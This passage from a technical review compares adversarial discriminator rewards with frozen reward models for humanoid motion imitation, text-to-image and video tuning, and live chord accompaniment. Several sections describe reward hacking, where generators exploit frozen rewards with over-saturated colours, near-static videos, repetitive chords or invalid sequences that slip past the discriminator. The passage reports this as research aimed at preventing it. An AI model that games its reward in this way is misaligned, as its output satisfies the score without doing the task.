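Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured saturation as the difference between the discriminator's average log-odds for real examples and for the agent's. They trained on 12 recordings across three simulated bodies and compared PDM with AMP and a version called AMP-Rollout. AMP-Rollout also uses motion the robot has performed, but from a single recording of an already trained tracking policy.

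| Compared with AMP, on 12 recordings | AMP-Rollout | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap in log-odds | 10 | 12 |
| Lower tracking error | 6 | 7 |

PDM had the smallest gap of the three on every recording, but it tracked more accurately than AMP on only seven of them. The benefit was largest for cartwheels and kicks. Running and walking left little room for improvement because the robot could already perform the retargeted motion. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward. Each gap also comes from a different discriminator, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

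### Matching the noise

Using motion that the robot could perform reduced the gap only slightly. Random variation in the real examples seems to have mattered more. During training, a policy adds random noise to its actions to explore. PDM's tracking policy also adds noise, but AMP-Rollout's recording contains none.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the effect on a running motion. They froze a trained tracking policy and varied the standard deviation of its noise, while keeping the task policy's at 0.05. With no noise in the real examples, the scores first came together and then separated sharply, as in AMP. With noise of 0.05, they stayed close together and the discriminator's loss settled near 0.69. This is ln 2, the average loss of a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. At 0.1, the scores separated again, about as far as at 0.03.

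The researchers attribute this to the wider range of states in noisy examples, which makes overfitting harder. They also found that the discriminator relied on a few features when the examples had no noise, and on many when they did. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. If only the agent's movements are noisy, the discriminator can identify the agent by the noise. This would explain why the scores were closest when the two amounts of noise matched.

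The task policy tracked the motion best at a noise level of 0.03, although the discriminator was least able to separate the two policies at 0.05. Too much noise degrades the example, and at 0.1 the tracking policy failed every time. Making the discriminator as uncertain as possible is therefore not the aim.

The tracking policy can also receive an adversarial reward for resembling the task policy. In another experiment, when that was its only reward, both policies failed to perform the motion, but the reward stayed at about 0.69, the same as when they succeeded. The discriminator measured only whether the two policies matched, so without the tracking reward, nothing tied them to the recording.

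### PDM on a real humanoid

Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran PDM's policies on the PM01, a 42-kilogram humanoid robot about 1.5 metres tall. It walked, crawled, jumped, climbed stairs and performed a forward flip. It also climbed onto platforms 0.40 and 0.56 metres high without sensing their height, although its recording showed only the lower one. Training had included simulated boxes up to 0.8 metres high. After a hard push, the robot fell and got up again, though it hadn't practised that combination as a task.

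For climbing, flipping and getting up, the task rewards specified almost nothing about how to move. AMP failed at all three in simulation under the same conditions. In the getting-up task, its robot got stuck with its body bent and its head on the ground. The researchers chose these conditions to make the policy depend on the adversarial reward, so AMP might do better with more detailed task rewards or cleaner recordings. AMP did learn to walk with fuller rewards, but in simulation it used more energy than PDM at every speed tested. Its cost of transport, the energy used relative to weight and distance, was 3.74 at 0.5 metres per second and 3.03 at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.83 and 2.72 for PDM.

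The real-robot results are demonstrations without success rates, and they don't include AMP's policies. PDM's training iterations take 1.5 to 2 times as long as those of a single policy, and each task needs its own discriminator. The task policy can still leave out parts of the recorded motion. PDM also reintroduces the hand-designed tracking reward that AMP had replaced, but only for the tracking policy.

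## Image and music generators tuned with an adversarial reward

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve trained image and music generators. The reward usually comes from a frozen network that predicts which pictures people will like or checks whether a picture matches its prompt. Researchers can change the reward while keeping the generator and prompts the same, which allows a fairly direct comparison between frozen reward models and discriminators trained alongside the generator.

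### What frozen rewards do to pictures

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an image generator called Janus-Pro with four frozen rewards:

- HPS, a network that learned from people's choices between pictures
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt
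- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward used alone improved the measures most similar to it and lowered others. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and its measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. The detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which were often duplicated or distorted. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier progress, but the colours stayed unrealistic. All four rewards also did not prevent structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

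To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing such an error. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because an object detector still detects a chair when it has an extra leg.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model to answer yes or no to whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure, which needs only about 200 labelled pictures, improves the question by examining pictures that the current wording gets wrong, proposing new wordings and keeping the best. ArtifactReward gave a higher reward to the clean picture in 80% of the pairs, though that figure would overstate its accuracy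 if the pairs overlap with the pictures used to tune the question.

The table shows how GPT-4o scored pictures from the larger version of Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
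| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward made pictures more realistic, but the judge rated them less attractive. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the loss of exaggerated colour. HPS clearly did damage here, but on the smaller Janus-Pro, HPS alone raised all three scores. ArtifactReward is a frozen network too, so a generator could in principle also learn to exploit it.

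### Retraining the reward model

A co-trained discriminator offers a more general remedy, an idea that predates today's text-to-image models. Ak, Xu and colleagues (2020) rewarded an image generator with a PatchGAN discriminator's scores in *Incorporating Reinforced Adversarial Learning in Autoregressive Image Generation*. They had to rescale the scores because they could change drastically after each discriminator update, even with a gradient penalty.

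In November 2025, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. Their method, Adv-GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The generator makes 16 pictures for a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and each score becomes an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), computed over the 16 pictures.
3. A policy-gradient update makes pictures with positive advantages more probable.
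4. The reward model trains to score reference pictures above generated ones.

The first three steps make up group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network. Flow-GRPO, the main baseline, applies them to image generators with a frozen reward. The advantage formula also suits a changing discriminator, because an update that shifts or rescales all the scores for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged.

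The reference pictures come from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so the "real" examples are generated too. Step 4 varies with the reward.

PickScore, like HPS, was trained on people's choices between pictures. Mao and colleagues retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image network, but only when generated pictures outscore the references on average, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking. They report that generated pictures outscored the references throughout training, which suggests that this condition held most of the time.

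Another version builds a discriminator on DINO, a frozen image network unrelated to the detector's task of finding named objects. A small trainable head scores DINO's features for the whole picture and for randomly chosen patches, and the reward weights the whole-picture and patch scores 7 to 3. Training updates the head ten times for each generator update.

The third reward uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check whether the picture contains the requested words. This check is a fixed rule and can't learn from reference pictures, so Mao and colleagues add a reward for similarity to a reference, measured with CLIP. This version has no discriminator and isn't adversarial.

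### Whether the reward model sees the prompt

PickScore receives the prompt along with the picture, but the retraining loss that Mao and colleagues give for it compares only reference and generated pictures. The loss includes no mismatched pairs of prompts and pictures to keep PickScore sensitive to the prompt. The DINO discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't penalise a picture for showing the wrong subject.

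Nevertheless, the DINO version followed prompts better than the untuned model. Its score on GenEval, which checks for requested objects and their properties, rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and its accuracy at rendering requested words rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Like ROAD's one-step generators, Stable Diffusion 3 already followed prompts before this training. Garbled letters and incomplete objects also make a picture easier to distinguish from Qwen-Image's, so removing them raises the reward even if the discriminator doesn't see the prompt.

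### Human comparisons with Flow-GRPO

Twelve experts compared pictures from different systems. Each comparison used 100 prompts, with three experts judging each pair.

| Adv-GRPO version | Compared with | Judged on | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO, frozen PickScore | quality | 70.0% |
| OCR + CLIP similarity | Flow-GRPO, OCR | aesthetics | 85.3% |
| DINO discriminator | untuned model | aesthetics | 72.4% |
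| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen DINO similarity | quality | 66.3% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen DINO similarity | aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO discriminator | Flow-GRPO, frozen PickScore | quality | 93.5% |

The 85.3% is the largest gain over a baseline with the same task reward, but it comes from the version without a discriminator, so it shows that a second, fixed reward can help a great deal. The 70% is better evidence for co-training, because the two systems start from the same reward model and only one retrains it. The improvement barely lowered PickScore itself, where Adv-GRPO reached 22.78 and Flow-GRPO 22.82, up from 21.70 before tuning. With a penalty for departing from the original model, the usual defence against reward hacking, the score reached only 21.84.

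Mao and colleagues say that their method leaves some bias. Optimising PickScore still tends to lower image quality relative to the untuned model, and optimising OCR slightly reduces aesthetics. They think retraining an existing reward model mainly restrains it and doesn't improve pictures in every respect, which is why they tried DINO. The DINO version avoids PickScore's biases but adopts the style of its reference images, so Stable Diffusion 3 learned to draw anime when the references were anime pictures.

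### Live accompaniment for musicians

When a music model hacks its reward, its music can sound pleasant and still be useless. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords under a live melody. It chooses a chord for every sixteenth note without knowing the melody's current or future notes. Frozen networks reward it for chords that suit the melody, but this reward alone favours a few safe chords. One musician said of ReaLchords, an earlier system, that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

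The new system, GAPT, adds a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those of real songs. For a melody x and chord sequence y, the total reward is

R = R_harmony(x, y) + R_rules(x, y) − log(1 − D(y))

The last term is GAIL's reward. The rules penalise invalid sequences, silence, early endings, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The discriminator penalises dull but harmonious sequences, and the harmony reward penalises realistic sequences that ignore the melody.

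Wu and colleagues give two reasons why updating both networks together is unstable. A discriminator that learns too fast saturates, and every update changes the reward that the policy is trying to maximise. They therefore train in two phases:

- For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the policy.
- For the remaining 800, it updates only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0.

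A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the discriminator is updated only once it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than fake. It received 40 updates in the first phase and 27 in the second, about one for every 30 policy updates. For most of the second phase, the policy was learning from a frozen discriminator. An exploit that pushed the average reward above 1.0 would trigger retraining, but a weaker one could persist. The paper's ablations don't vary the update schedule, so the schedule's contribution is unknown.

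In simulation, Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord. They scored diversity by estimating the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
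| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GAPT, discriminator also given melody | 0.467 | 23.5 | 0.443 | 10.1 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity. Across three training runs, the gain in diversity on the test songs was several times the variation between runs, while the gain in harmony was only about as large as that variation. The diversity score relies on a network that also supplied part of the harmony reward, so an independent measure would be more convincing.

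Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions, and it scored significantly higher than ReaLchords on how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. The musicians didn't try a version of GAPT that lacked the discriminator, and ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied actions. The ratings therefore support GAPT as a whole more than they support the discriminator.

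Showing the melody to the discriminator made the results worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords. The harmony reward already makes the chords depend on the melody, just as the L1 loss makes the output depend on the input in pix2pix.

The discriminator didn't stop every exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy began producing invalid sequences that broke the format for starting and holding a chord. Every real song follows this format, so the violation should have been easy for the discriminator to detect. Perhaps the discriminator updated too rarely, or the other rewards outweighed its reward. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

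### Frozen and co-trained rewards on the same data

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of reward is in *FAIL*, where Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned the image generator FLUX towards 13,000 pictures made by Gemini 3 Pro, one for each prompt. They trained one reward model to prefer Gemini's pictures to FLUX's and then froze it. They also trained a discriminator on the same pictures, but kept updating it on FLUX's newest outputs. They tested each reward both by passing its gradients to the generator and by passing only its score.

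| Training | Steps | Prompt following (UniGenBench) | Human preference (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | – | 51.8 | 8.71 |
| Supervised | – | 58.2 | 9.28 |
| Frozen model, gradients | 50 | 59.8 | 10.18 |
| Frozen model, gradients | 400 | 58.0 | 8.90 |
| Frozen model, score only | 50 | 55.8 | 8.03 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.8 | 10.73 |
| Co-trained discriminator, gradients | 400 | 62.2 | 10.82 |
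| Co-trained discriminator, score only | 400 | 64.8 | 11.41 |

The frozen model's reward kept rising while the independent measures fell. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its small training set, so a larger frozen model might stay reliable for longer. Online DPO uses no discriminator and always treats Gemini's picture as better than FLUX's current one. It did about as well as the discriminator with gradients, so repeatedly comparing the references with fresh outputs may account for much of the benefit.

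Giving the discriminator the prompt made little difference when it supplied only its score. A DINO discriminator without the prompt reached 64.2 on prompt following, compared with 64.8 for a vision-language model that received it.

The score-only version was close to its best after 50 steps, but with further optimisation it collapsed after about 450, despite co-training. The version with gradients learned more slowly and was still improving at 2,000 steps.

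Ma and colleagues also combined their discriminator with the frozen preference model HPSv3. In the score-only setting, tuning with HPSv3 alone gave 61.3 on prompt following and an HPSv3 score of 12.56. Adding the discriminator raised prompt following to 64.3 but lowered the HPSv3 score to 11.75.

### When the moving reward fails

Video generation shows more clearly how training on an adversarial reward can fail. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, kept retraining a reward model on a generator's latest videos and passed its gradients to the generator. The share of videos with substantial motion rose from 68% to 90% by step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750. The generator had learned to make nearly static videos, which do well on measures of consistency between frames. Training with a frozen reward model also reduced motion.

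Su and colleagues trace the failure to the generator's objective, which required a score of 0.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the loss kept pushing the generator when there was nothing left to learn from the score. Their method, CoRe, stops pushing once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. It also pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one.

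They also train the reward model to score poor-quality real videos below good ones, because a discriminator that only separates real from generated videos measures how real a video looks, not how good it is. Like mismatched pairs, these examples remain useful when the reward model can no longer tell generated videos from real ones.

CoRe was still producing lively videos at step 600. The evidence that it improves videos overall is weaker. Su and colleagues report an average quality score of 84.1, up from 81.4 for the untuned generator, but the two runs of the full method listed in their appendix average 81.0 and 81.4.

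In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report better results when training an image generator to work in four steps instead of 40. Their discriminator receives the prompt and gives a reward at every step, including for unfinished pictures. Frozen HPS and PickScore rewards had produced blur and colour bias in a four-step generator. AdvDMD scored 84.65 on a prompt-following benchmark, just above the original model's 84.55. That figure matches the score of the version that also used frozen preference rewards. The version with only the discriminator's reward scored 84.06.

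### How often to update the discriminator

| System | Discriminator updates |
|---|---|
| Ak and colleagues | 100 in advance, then 5 per policy update |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | only while generated pictures outscore references |
| Adv-GRPO with DINO | 10 per generator update |
| GAPT | 1 per 5 policy updates, then only when the reward exceeds 1.0 |
| FAIL | 25-step warm-up, then 1 per round of policy training |
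| AdvDMD | 5 per generator update |
| CoRe | 10 per generator update |

The ratios differ so much partly because the discriminators differ. Adv-GRPO with DINO, AdvDMD and CoRe train only a small head on top of existing features, which limits how quickly the discriminator can become too strong for the generator. GAPT trains a whole network as deep as its policy, and chord sequences are much simpler than pictures, so its discriminator could easily become too strong. AdvDMD also postpones most reinforcement learning until the generator and discriminator are good enough for the scores to be reliable.

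GRPO can also amplify noise in the reward, which no update schedule solves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce the same advantages as 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The differences in the second set may be only noise, but the generator learns from them just as strongly. They instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch and give large differences extra weight. With frozen rewards, this raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for ordinary GRPO.

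This flaw could be worse with a co-trained discriminator, whose scores become more similar as the generator approaches the references. Dividing by their shrinking standard deviation would magnify the remaining noise. This may have contributed to the collapse of FAIL's score-only version, which normalises its rewards in the same way.

### Known exploits and unknown ones

Other recent papers differ on whether to use an adversarial reward. *AdaGen* (2026) trains one alongside its image-generation policy because an adversarial reward needs no human preference data and, unlike FID, can score each picture separately. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead adds a separate reward to discourage each known exploit. One checks for unrequested garbled text. Others compare a picture with the original model's output for the same prompt to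 detect unwanted drift.

Someone has to notice an exploit before writing a reward against it, whereas a discriminator can respond to any difference it detects between generated and reference data. But it doesn't distinguish flaws from improvements, so it may lower a picture's score for being visibly better than the references. It also doesn't penalise flaws that the references share, and Ma and colleagues warn that a generator trained this way will copy any bias or harmful content in the references.
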